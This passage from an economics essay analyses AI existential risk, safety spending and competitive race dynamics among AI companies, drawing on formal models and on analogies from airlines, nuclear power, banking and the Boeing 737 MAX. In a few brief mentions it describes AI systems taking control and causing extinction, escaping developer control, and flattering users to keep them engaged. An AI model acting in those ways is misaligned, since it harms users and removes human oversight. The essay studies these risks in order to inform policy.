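If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than 10% growth does, because wellbeing has a ceiling and fast growth already brings people close to it. If γ is 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, Jones's formula gives a risk cut-off of about 10% for growth alone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Reasonable economists could therefore accept those estimates, use ordinary values of γ and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

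Longer lives raise the cut-off sharply because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. A person who accepts some risk of dying from AI in return for a lower risk of dying from cancer is trading one chance of death for another. When Jones gives future people much more weight, the cut-off for a singularity with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only wealth. If AI also brings longer lives, the cut-off rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would enjoy them.

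It would be a mistake to read the last figure as advice to accept a 90% risk of extinction.

Jones's formula treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. The calculation also compares only adopting the AI now with never adopting it. If people could get the same medical advances ten years later from a safer system, they should weigh the danger of going ahead now against a ten-year wait for those advances, not against losing them permanently. Jones says delay may be the best choice while the risk can still be lowered.

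A γ above 1 makes growth safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because rich people buy protection, but it makes the gamble on AI less attractive in Jones's, because rich people have little use for more wealth. The two results are compatible, though they can seem to support opposite advice. As people get richer, they should want to escape the risks they already live with and be less willing to take a new one for more money.

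### Paying to reduce the danger

In a later paper, Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 of output per person each year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a death rate of about 0.3%.

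In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones concludes that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if they care nothing for future generations. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly those where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

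These percentages look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the example, this lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare a decade of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which overstates the return on safety spending about tenfold. On a simpler calculation with the same inputs, spending becomes worthwhile when the risk reaches about 2.5%, so a 1% risk to people alive today doesn't justify it. The case for large spending still holds if people also value future generations, or if the surveyed AI researchers are roughly right, since their median estimates are above 2.5%.

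Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, also find that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They compare a future in which AI does all work and serves human interests with several in which it takes control and people die out, at once or later. The planner in their model would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build such AI at all unless the risk could be reduced to zero. The planner would accept some risk only if wellbeing is assumed to have no upper limit, and would still pay heavily for safety.

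Growiec and Prettner also raise a difficulty for Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose planner keeps adjusting safety policy forever. They expect people to lose that power permanently if AI takes over the main decisions. Wealth gained after that couldn't buy safety, because nobody would be able to spend it that way. Anyone who expects a takeover therefore has to rely on people paying for protection before they are rich.

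### What happens without a planner

All of these economists give the decision to a planner who weighs costs and benefits for everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner may care little about the distant future, but still acts on behalf of the whole world and can enforce the decision. They write that acceleration usually raises risk only if it adds to the danger directly or if there are "sufficiently extreme policy failures". Whether faster innovation raises risk therefore depends in large part on how far real policy falls short of the planner's.

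There is some reason to think the world does far too little to reduce existential risk. Ord estimated that it spent about $100 million specifically on this in 2020, or roughly 0.0001% of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending that also protects against smaller disasters. But nobody coordinates that effort globally.

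Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, made a related objection in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), Aschenbrenner's first draft of the theory. He argued that rivalry can drive people to spend money on dangerous things no matter how rich they are. A planner for the whole world would have no reason to build nuclear weapons, yet some of the richest countries own thousands of them. Growing wealth makes people want more safety, but it also gives rivals more to spend on competing.

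AI companies are in a similar position. Jones writes that their decisions have "huge externalities" and suggests that governments might tax AI chips to pay for safety research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that even a developer that fully accounts for its own ruin will release a system too early, because it ignores everyone else's. Growiec and Prettner add that competition can force companies to hand decisions to AI even if they would rather not.

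In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, the hazard rate never starts to fall if competing companies put all the gains from better technology into more consumption and more technology, and nobody makes them pay for safety. The hazard rate doubles about every 35 years if technology grows by 2% a year, and about every 17 years if it grows by 4%. Catastrophe is certain at either growth rate, but it comes sooner with faster growth.

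## How competition for growth can erode safety margins

Each AI company sets its own safety spending while rivals try to take its customers. Economists who have modelled this situation mostly find that competing companies accept more risk than they would if they decided together, even when a catastrophe would ruin all of them. These economists disagree about whether more rivals increase the risk, and about whether it falls when companies know how far along the others are.

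### Commercial pressure and other reasons to hurry

Commercial pressure can make a company hurry, because rivals may win its customers and investors may refuse to fund it. Governments and scientists can have other reasons to hurry. A government may want a technology before an adversary gets it, and a scientist may want to be the first to make it work.

The Manhattan Project had no customers or investors, yet its leaders considered risking everyone's lives. Polborn (2025) recounts in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that the project's physicists worried a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders, first thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. He later set a limit of about three in a million, and the project went ahead when the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn calls such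 precision a fantasy because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

Competition between American AI companies and competition with China call for different remedies. A law that bound every American AI company would reduce the pressure they put on one another, but would do nothing about a race with China. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models the race between nations. Companies face both pressures. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that American companies and policymakers also feared losing their lead to China. An executive who wants lighter rules has a reason to talk about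 China instead of revenue, so companies' statements are weak evidence of which pressure is stronger.

### How the pressure could reach safety work

When a rival is about to release a model, each extra week of testing costs a company sales. Testing is the most obvious place to save time, but shortening it reduces the safety margin.

Competitive pressure can also shift staff and computing power away from safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) divides a company's chips among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research, and a chip used for one can't be used for the others. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to stronger models and 5% to safety. Moving chips from safety research to research on stronger models reduces the safety margin in two ways, because safeguards improve more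 slowly and the worst harm the system could do grows faster.

Companies also write many of their own rules for releasing models, and they can change them. For example, a company might allow itself to release a riskier model if a rival has already released a similar one. Each company could then cite the other to justify releasing riskier models.

Some harm falls on the customers themselves. A chatbot that flatters people and keeps them talking may earn more than one that tells them to log off and see a doctor. A company that trains its models to increase use may make a popular product that harms some of its heaviest users.

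Investors add to the pressure when they have paid a share price that only fast growth would justify. If the company then grows slowly, it has to raise its next funding round on worse terms or go without. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, however much damage the company does, so a gamble with a large possible gain can suit them even when it is bad for everyone else.

These are ways in which pressure could act, and whether companies have given in to it is a matter for their record.

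### A company without rivals

Externalities can lead a company to take too much risk even without competitors. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, start with this case. Suppose a safe AI system would earn a company $1 billion and be worth another $4 billion to its customers. An unsafe one would cause $50 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay $2 billion. If the company has to decide once, with no chance to test, it will release the system when

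chance that it is safe × $1 billion > chance that it is unsafe × $2 billion

The company therefore goes ahead at any risk below 33%. Society as a whole gains $5 billion from a safe system and loses $50 billion from an unsafe one, so it should accept a risk of no more than about 9%. At a risk of 20%, the company expects to make $400 million and society expects to lose $6 billion.

Choi and colleagues show that the two limits coincide when

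company's liability = total harm ÷ (1 + customers' benefit ÷ company's profit)

In the example, the liability comes to $10 billion, which is less than the total harm because the company also ignores most of the good it does. If the courts made it pay the full $50 billion, it would refuse to release anything with a risk above 2%, and customers would lose a product that was worth the risk.

Liability works less well for the largest catastrophes. A company can't pay more than it owns, so any harm beyond that doesn't affect its calculations, and after human extinction there would be no court to make it pay.

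### Two companies and one prize

Rivalry adds a second problem, which a small game can show. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 50. Each company can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 12% if one rushes and 20% if both do. Each company expects

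chance of no catastrophe × chance of winning × 100 − chance of catastrophe × 50

If both companies are careful, each expects 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 45. A company that rushes alone expects 0.88 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.12 × 50 = 64.4. The table gives company A's result first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 45 and 45 | 11.6 and 64.4 |
| A rushes | 64.4 and 11.6 | 30 and 30 |

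A does better by rushing whether B is careful (64.4 instead of 45) or rushes (30 instead of 11.6). B faces the same choice, so both rush and each ends up with 30, although each could have had 45 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also the simplest form of a race to the bottom, and it happens even though both companies understand the risk and care about it.

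To remove the dilemma, somebody would have to change one of the numbers enough that being careful pays whatever the rival does.

| What changes | Original value | Value that removes the dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a company wins by rushing alone | 80% | below about 58% |
| Cost of a catastrophe to each company | 50 | above about 327 |
| Size of the prize | 100 | below about 15 |
| Share of the prize that the winner gives the loser | 0% | above about 37% |

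The advantage from rushing is the easiest of these to change enough to make being careful the better choice. If a company that rushes alone has a 57% chance of winning, it expects 44.2, slightly less than the 45 it would get by being careful. Liability has to rise more than sixfold to have the same effect, because rushing alone adds only seven percentage points to the risk but 30 to the chance of winning.

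Greater danger doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the risk is 27% when one company rushes and 40% when both do. Rushing against a careful rival now brings in slightly less than 45, so two careful companies have no reason to change. But if the rival rushes, a careful company can expect only 1.1, compared with 10 from rushing. So both companies may be careful or both may rush, depending on what each expects of the other. Companies can solve this game with trust or some way to check on each other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a company would cheat even a rival it fully trusted. Axios called the AI race a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but a post titled *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that plausible payoffs don't fit that description.

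Even if the companies escaped the dilemma, they would only reach the result that is best for them. If outsiders also lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, the 5% risk from two careful companies would give those outsiders an average loss of 50, which neither company would take into account.

### What teams know about one another

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave an early mathematical account of such a race, with any number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where

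score = ability − safety

The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so if it chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With n teams, the two effects balance when

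safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. At that point the teams are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that none of them can do better by changing its choice alone. They might reach it by a ratchet, in which each team cuts a little because the others have, until nobody gains from another cut. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of ability (μ) | No team knows any ability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
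|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. So does a wider range of ability, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowing each other's ability also raises the danger, because teams can react to a close race only if they know it is close. When everyone's ability is public, the leading team cuts its safety just enough that the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. Its safety level then equals its lead in ability divided by the level of enmity. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

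The model leaves out how teams might react to one another's choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game over several turns and based their choices on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants' attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. Playing a simple game is very different from running a company, but the result suggests that a laggard may be more dangerous than a leader.

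### Racing for something with negative expected value

Some heads of AI companies have warned that AI could be catastrophic while spending billions of dollars to build it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers an explanation of how those warnings could be sincere. In the paper's model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

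They also find that a company can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, a company expects to lose on average but races anyway. The earlier game's prize of 100 and loss of 50 can illustrate why. In this example, AGI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and the companies are equally likely to win.

| Companies | What each expects if all race |
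|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 20 |
| 4 | 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 50 = 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 50 = −1 |

With five companies, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out while the other four carry on at the same risk expects to lose 15 instead of 1, because it would still suffer from a catastrophe and could no longer win the prize. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, companies in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

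Companies might therefore sincerely ask for rules that bind all of them. Bueno de Mesquita points out that with such rules, no company would need to cut safety to keep up. A company that wants to keep out new competitors could make the same request, and we can't use the model to determine which motive a company has.

In this model, government limits on computing power delay AGI but can make it more dangerous when it arrives. The effect on danger depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. When there are few companies, each can use extra resources for safety as well as speed, so a limit can reduce both. Suppose a company with 100 units of computing power uses 70 for speed and 30 for safety. If a limit of 80 makes it cut speed only to 65, it has just 15 left for safety, so AGI comes later but is more dangerous. In a crowded market, extra resources make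 AGI more dangerous, so a limit reduces the danger.

Dziuda favours policies that reduce the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so they can afford both safety and progress. The paper also finds a possible role for a cautious public project. Both would concentrate power, a danger that a model of speed and safety doesn't measure.

### Whether more rivals make it worse

A year earlier, Polborn had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the 2025 paper, developers choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, and the least restricted version determines the risk for everyone. A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one therefore gives up power without making anybody safer. As a result, all the developers loosen their restrictions to match the one that most wants to win.

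A single developer would choose a safer level of power than competing developers would. The danger is greatest with two developers and falls as more join, provided that none of them values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. With more competitors, a small increase in power is less likely to decide the winner, so each developer has less to gain by taking a risk. Polborn points out that the loss from a catastrophe is about the same however many competitors there are.

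In Polborn's worked example, developers accept much more risk when a slightly more powerful system is more likely to win. Each developer in the example values winning only a tenth as much as it fears catastrophe. If a system that is 10% more powerful than its only rival wins 57% of the time, two developers choose a risk of about 7%, and five choose about 4.5%. If the same advantage wins 95% of the time, two developers accept a risk of 42%, and five accept 32%. These are the safest stable outcomes. Everyone being as reckless as possible is also always stable, since no developer gains by being the only careful one.

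The two papers differ on what an extra company changes. In the 2025 paper, it mainly makes each company less likely to win by taking more risk. In the 2026 paper, it takes a share of a fixed pool of resources, and companies with smaller shares sacrifice safety for speed. Risk also rises with the number of companies in Gan's calculations, as in the 2026 paper, although each company may race less hard if it brings its own additional danger. A fixed pool seems the more realistic assumption for AI in the short run, because chips are scarce and companies compete to buy them. The safest number of companies is still unclear, and a merger that leaves two equal rivals might not help if Polborn's earlier model is right.

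### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Choi and colleagues model two companies deciding when to release systems that already exist. Each company can release its system now, or test it and decide later. Whoever releases first keeps more than half of the market if both systems turn out to be safe. The lead lasts because early users supply data that improves the system, a better system helps programmers build the next one, and customers who have adapted their work to one system find it hard to switch.

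They define a race to the bottom as a case in which both companies release early although their combined profits, or society's welfare, would be highest if both waited. For example, a safe system might earn 100 in each of two periods and an unsafe one might cost 900 in liability. Testing reveals for certain whether a system is safe, and the companies' systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The companies split profits and liability equally if they release together, and if one releases first, it keeps 70% of the later market. Each company's expected profit is then as follows.

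| Risk that the systems are unsafe | Both wait | Both release now | Releases alone | Waits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 44.5 | 39.5 | 52.3 | 26.7 |
| 12% | 44.0 | 34.0 | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| 14% | 43.0 | 23.0 | 20.2 | 25.8 |

At 11%, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma and both release. At 14%, both wait, because the likely liability outweighs the advantage of being first. At 12%, each wants to do whatever the other does, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. A rumour that a rival is about to release could be enough to start it.

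Such races are more likely when rival companies have similar systems. If two rivals' systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, a company whose own system is safe can expect the other's to be safe too, so it has more to gain by taking customers first. This is relevant to AI because companies build their leading models in much the same way.

If tests are poor, competition can have the opposite effect and lead both companies to wait. Suppose that the risk is 15%, tests catch an unsafe system only 75% of the time, and the first company keeps 60% of the market. If one company released its system now, the other would learn from the result, and together they would earn 35. But the company that released would get only 1, and the other would get 34. So both wait, and each earns 13. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It is insufficient in the sense that the companies together earn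 26 instead of 35. Where the harm to society would be very large, society may be better off if both wait.

All of these results assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after its first failure, with no further damage. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for an AI system that escapes its developer's control or a model whose weights anyone can download. If a company can't undo the release, it learns nothing useful by going first, and the case for waiting is stronger.

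### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Companies race partly because they ignore the losses they impose on others and partly because they want to beat their rivals. Gan tries to separate these motives for three companies in a period of accelerating AI progress. Under a common rule that served all their interests, the companies would accept another month of delay if it lowered the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company racing on its own would require a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Ignoring the others' losses accounts for only 0.5 points of that figure, and the hope of winning accounts for 7.5.

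| What the companies do | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 18 months | 75% |
| Choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| Follow a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If the companies instead counted all the danger from their own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%. The two motives reinforce each other, so the share of the risk gap between racing and a common rule that is due to each depends on which is removed first. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of that gap when averaged over the two orders.

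The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest to make companies race at that speed. These figures can't show that real AI companies are racing too fast. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. But the calculation is consistent with the small game, in which companies became careful only after a huge increase in liability or a modest cut in the advantage of rushing.

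Devoting more computing power to safety also reduces risk less than one might expect. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%. It doesn't fall further partly because the companies respond by racing faster with all their remaining computing power.

### Whether rivals can slow down together

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. Gan is less optimistic. With two companies, if one slows down slightly, the other also slows a little. With three, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without winning it. With five, the prize must be worth more than 15 times that amount. Below those levels, the rivals speed up. Even when they slow, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule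 that applies to all of them.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without government intervention. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading company's technology gets ahead of it. Each company can speed up or stop at any time and can see what the other has built. The companies race if the danger to their profits is low, but not if it is high, because the leader would then rather pause than risk losing everything. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

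In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can develop technology internally for months before its rival finds out can build a larger lead before the rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of teams' capabilities increased the danger, but in their model each team chose a level of safety once and could not revise it. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep watching each other, so one that speeds up has to expect the other to do the same. This is more realistic for AI companies because they release new systems repeatedly, at least until one of them believes that the next system will settle the contest.

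The companies may also tolerate more danger than the public would. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both companies raced and by 5% if both kept pace with safety. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, racing together is more profitable as long as the risk it carries stays below about 5% a year. In Jones's example, where AI also brings growth of 10% a year, people should refuse it at an extinction risk of 2% a year.

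## When market forces favour safety

In most models of an AI race, safety takes time or computing power, so companies in competition are tempted to cut back on it. But a company can also gain from being safe if employees and customers prefer safe companies. Amodei says this idea led to the founding of Anthropic, and he calls the result a race to the top.

### How a race to the top would work

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses hiring to explain the mechanism. When a researcher with several job offers joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the other companies why they lost. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

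Suppose a safety practice costs $20 million a year and attracts ten researchers, each worth $3 million a year more to the company than the people it would otherwise have hired. The practice pays for itself, and rivals that keep losing researchers have a reason to copy it. Once every company has adopted it, none has a hiring advantage, but a company that dropped it would start to lose staff.

A three-month delay that cost $500 million in sales would be much harder to justify this way. The mechanism therefore favours practices that are cheap and easy for outsiders to see. In the earlier game with two companies and a prize of 100, the extra staff, customers and goodwill a company gained by being careful would have to be worth about 20 before being careful paid better than rushing.

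In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the interviewer asked for examples to answer a cynic who thought the company's mission was just marketing. Amodei mentioned its responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter security and release measures as models become more dangerous. Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy, and he said the other companies all followed within a few months. But governments were asking for similar policies at the time, so attracting recruits and customers may not have been the main reason they did. Anthropic has since changed its own policy, and rivals can copy looser rules just as easily.

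Amodei also said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, its AI model, for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences". If so, the delay is evidence that the company was sincere, but it counts against the idea that the market rewards caution.

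Amodei concedes that a leading company has more power to improve its rivals' safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, but less well. Anthropic has made AI safer overall only if the practices its rivals copied reduced the danger by more than the extra speed increased it. Amodei believes the company's record supports the strategy, though he now wants legislation as well.

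### Revenue, customers, gradual release and liability

A successful company can afford safety research. Anthropic paid a team to study what happens inside AI models for about four years before the work had any commercial value, and it published the results for rivals to use. But revenue also pays for stronger models. If a company divided its computing power as in Gan's scenario, doubling the total would add ten times as much to the work on stronger models as to safety.

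Customers have reasons to want safe systems. A bank that lets an AI agent move money needs the agent to follow instructions, so some alignment research improves the product. But customers will pay much less to prevent harm to strangers. A firm that buys a model to write software gains almost nothing when the same model refuses to help somebody else make a weapon. Buyers also can't easily judge how likely a rare failure is, so a company that has spent heavily on preventing one may struggle to charge more.

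Gradual release could make AI safer by exposing faults while they can do only limited damage. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. A company that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of finding it. After release, with a million conversations a day, the fault appears about ten times a day. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people have it. He hopes early signs of a danger in "model six" will show up in "model five".

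Gradual release works only if each model is just a little more capable than the last, and somebody notices its faults and can correct them. The company also needs time to learn from each release. If it releases model six before studying what went wrong with model five, the public bears the risk of model five without the benefit of learning from it. The case for gradual release therefore supports small steps, but doesn't by itself justify taking them quickly. Gradual release also doesn't help when a company can't undo a release.

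Liability can make harm expensive for the company that causes it, and insurance can make the company pay some of that cost in advance through premiums. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) notes that American law required nuclear plants to maintain about $660 million of liability insurance. Insurance encourages safety if the insurer charges careless operators more, which gives them a reason to improve before anyone is hurt. But the insurer must be able to recognise carelessness, which is difficult when a technology has a short record of accidents.

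### Whether profitable companies have fewer accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in one year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the year before. She used the earlier year's margin because an accident can itself hurt an airline's finances. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flights, and changes that affected every airline in a given year.

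An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the link was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. The link is therefore unlikely to exist only because some airlines have good managers, who achieve both high profits and few accidents.

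The link seemed strongest for smaller airlines. For the six largest, profits had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety in the United States, may have supervised those companies more tightly, or that they could borrow more easily in a bad year. She also looked at incidents, dangerous events that stop short of an accident. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents, but among the largest it was associated with more. These figures are weakened by their reliance on reporting, since a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one.

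A later study by a researcher named Madsen, covering 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, found a different pattern. *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, reports that airlines were safest when profits were far above or far below their goals. Each 10% deviation from the goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Accidents were most likely when profits were close to the goal, perhaps because a small saving on safety could then decide whether an airline met it. If AI companies behave similarly, a company about to overtake a rival may be more tempted to cut corners than one that is far behind.

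Neither study shows that competition makes airlines safer. If higher profits pay for maintenance and training, competition that reduces profits could do the opposite.

Nuclear power provides a more direct test of competition. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while these companies sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

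*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes national trends that affected both groups. Writing for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reported fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among workers at the sold reactors. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, which might have been expected to create more opportunities for something to go wrong.

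Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe reactor loses money when it has to shut down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If each megawatt-hour sells for $30 more than it costs to generate, a day's shutdown costs the owner $720,000. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to avoid shutdowns. Good maintenance therefore raised both profits and safety at the reactors that had entered the market.

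In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated part of the analysis after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence gives little support to the fear that the sales would make reactors more dangerous, but it doesn't firmly establish that they made reactors safer.

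No one can directly measure how the sales affected the risk of a meltdown, so Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a disaster. She warns that owners don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe, and that a plant close to retirement may skip repairs because it has little future profit to protect. Her explanation also relies on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, because otherwise the cheapest response to some faults would be to keep the plant running.

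### Companies with something to lose

A company with valuable future profits has a reason to avoid risks that could destroy it. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) uses this idea to explain why American banks got into trouble in the 1980s. The government insured their deposits for a premium that did not depend on how much risk they took. Depositors had little reason to care whether a bank was reckless, and a bank's owners could keep the winnings from a gamble while the insurer covered much of the loss.

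The bank's charter value, meaning the value of being allowed to stay in business, restrained the owners. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of earning the owners 30 or bankrupting the bank, and that the bank's future profits are worth 50 to them. On average, the gamble loses them 10, so they refuse it. If competition reduces those future profits to 10, the same gamble gains them 10 on average.

The working paper *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988) tested this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. According to Furlong and Kwan's *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (2005), the published result was that measures of bank risk rose as charter values fell. Their own study of 1986 to 2003 found that charter value restrained risk in the earlier years but had a weaker effect later, even though average charter values had risen. They attribute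 the weaker effect partly to stricter supervision and larger capital reserves, which gave banks other reasons to be careful.

Other economists dispute that competition makes banks riskier. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), Boyd and de Nicoló call the evidence "mixed" and point to effects that work in the opposite direction. Banks with few competitors can charge more for loans, which can push borrowers into taking risks. Suppose a business can borrow 100 for a safe project that returns 110, or for a risky one that returns 114 half the time and nothing otherwise. If it must repay 105, the safe project earns it 5 and the risky one an average of 4.5. If it must repay 109, the safe project earns 1 and the risky one an average of 2.5, so the higher rate gives the business a reason to choose the risky project, which makes the bank's loan riskier too.

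*Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003) argued that the traditional view had led regulators to encourage mergers as a remedy for unstable banks. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* models a third possibility, in which competition makes banks choose safer loans but still leaves them more likely to fail. Their lower profits give them less protection against losses, and this outweighs their greater caution.

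A leading AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has a lot to lose, so Keeley's reasoning suggests that it should be more careful than a struggling one. But its value may depend on investors' belief that it will stay ahead. If falling behind would destroy that value as surely as a serious accident would, a high valuation also gives managers a reason to hurry.

### A regulator that relied on the company

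Boeing also had a great deal to lose, with its best-selling aircraft at stake, but the prospect of losses did not prevent its mistakes. Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people and cost the company billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). The crashes were traceable to Boeing's design.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo and worked hard to cut costs and keep to its schedule. The new aircraft's larger engines affected its stability, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down. Boeing allowed MCAS to act on a reading from a single sensor, and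 most pilots didn't know the system existed.

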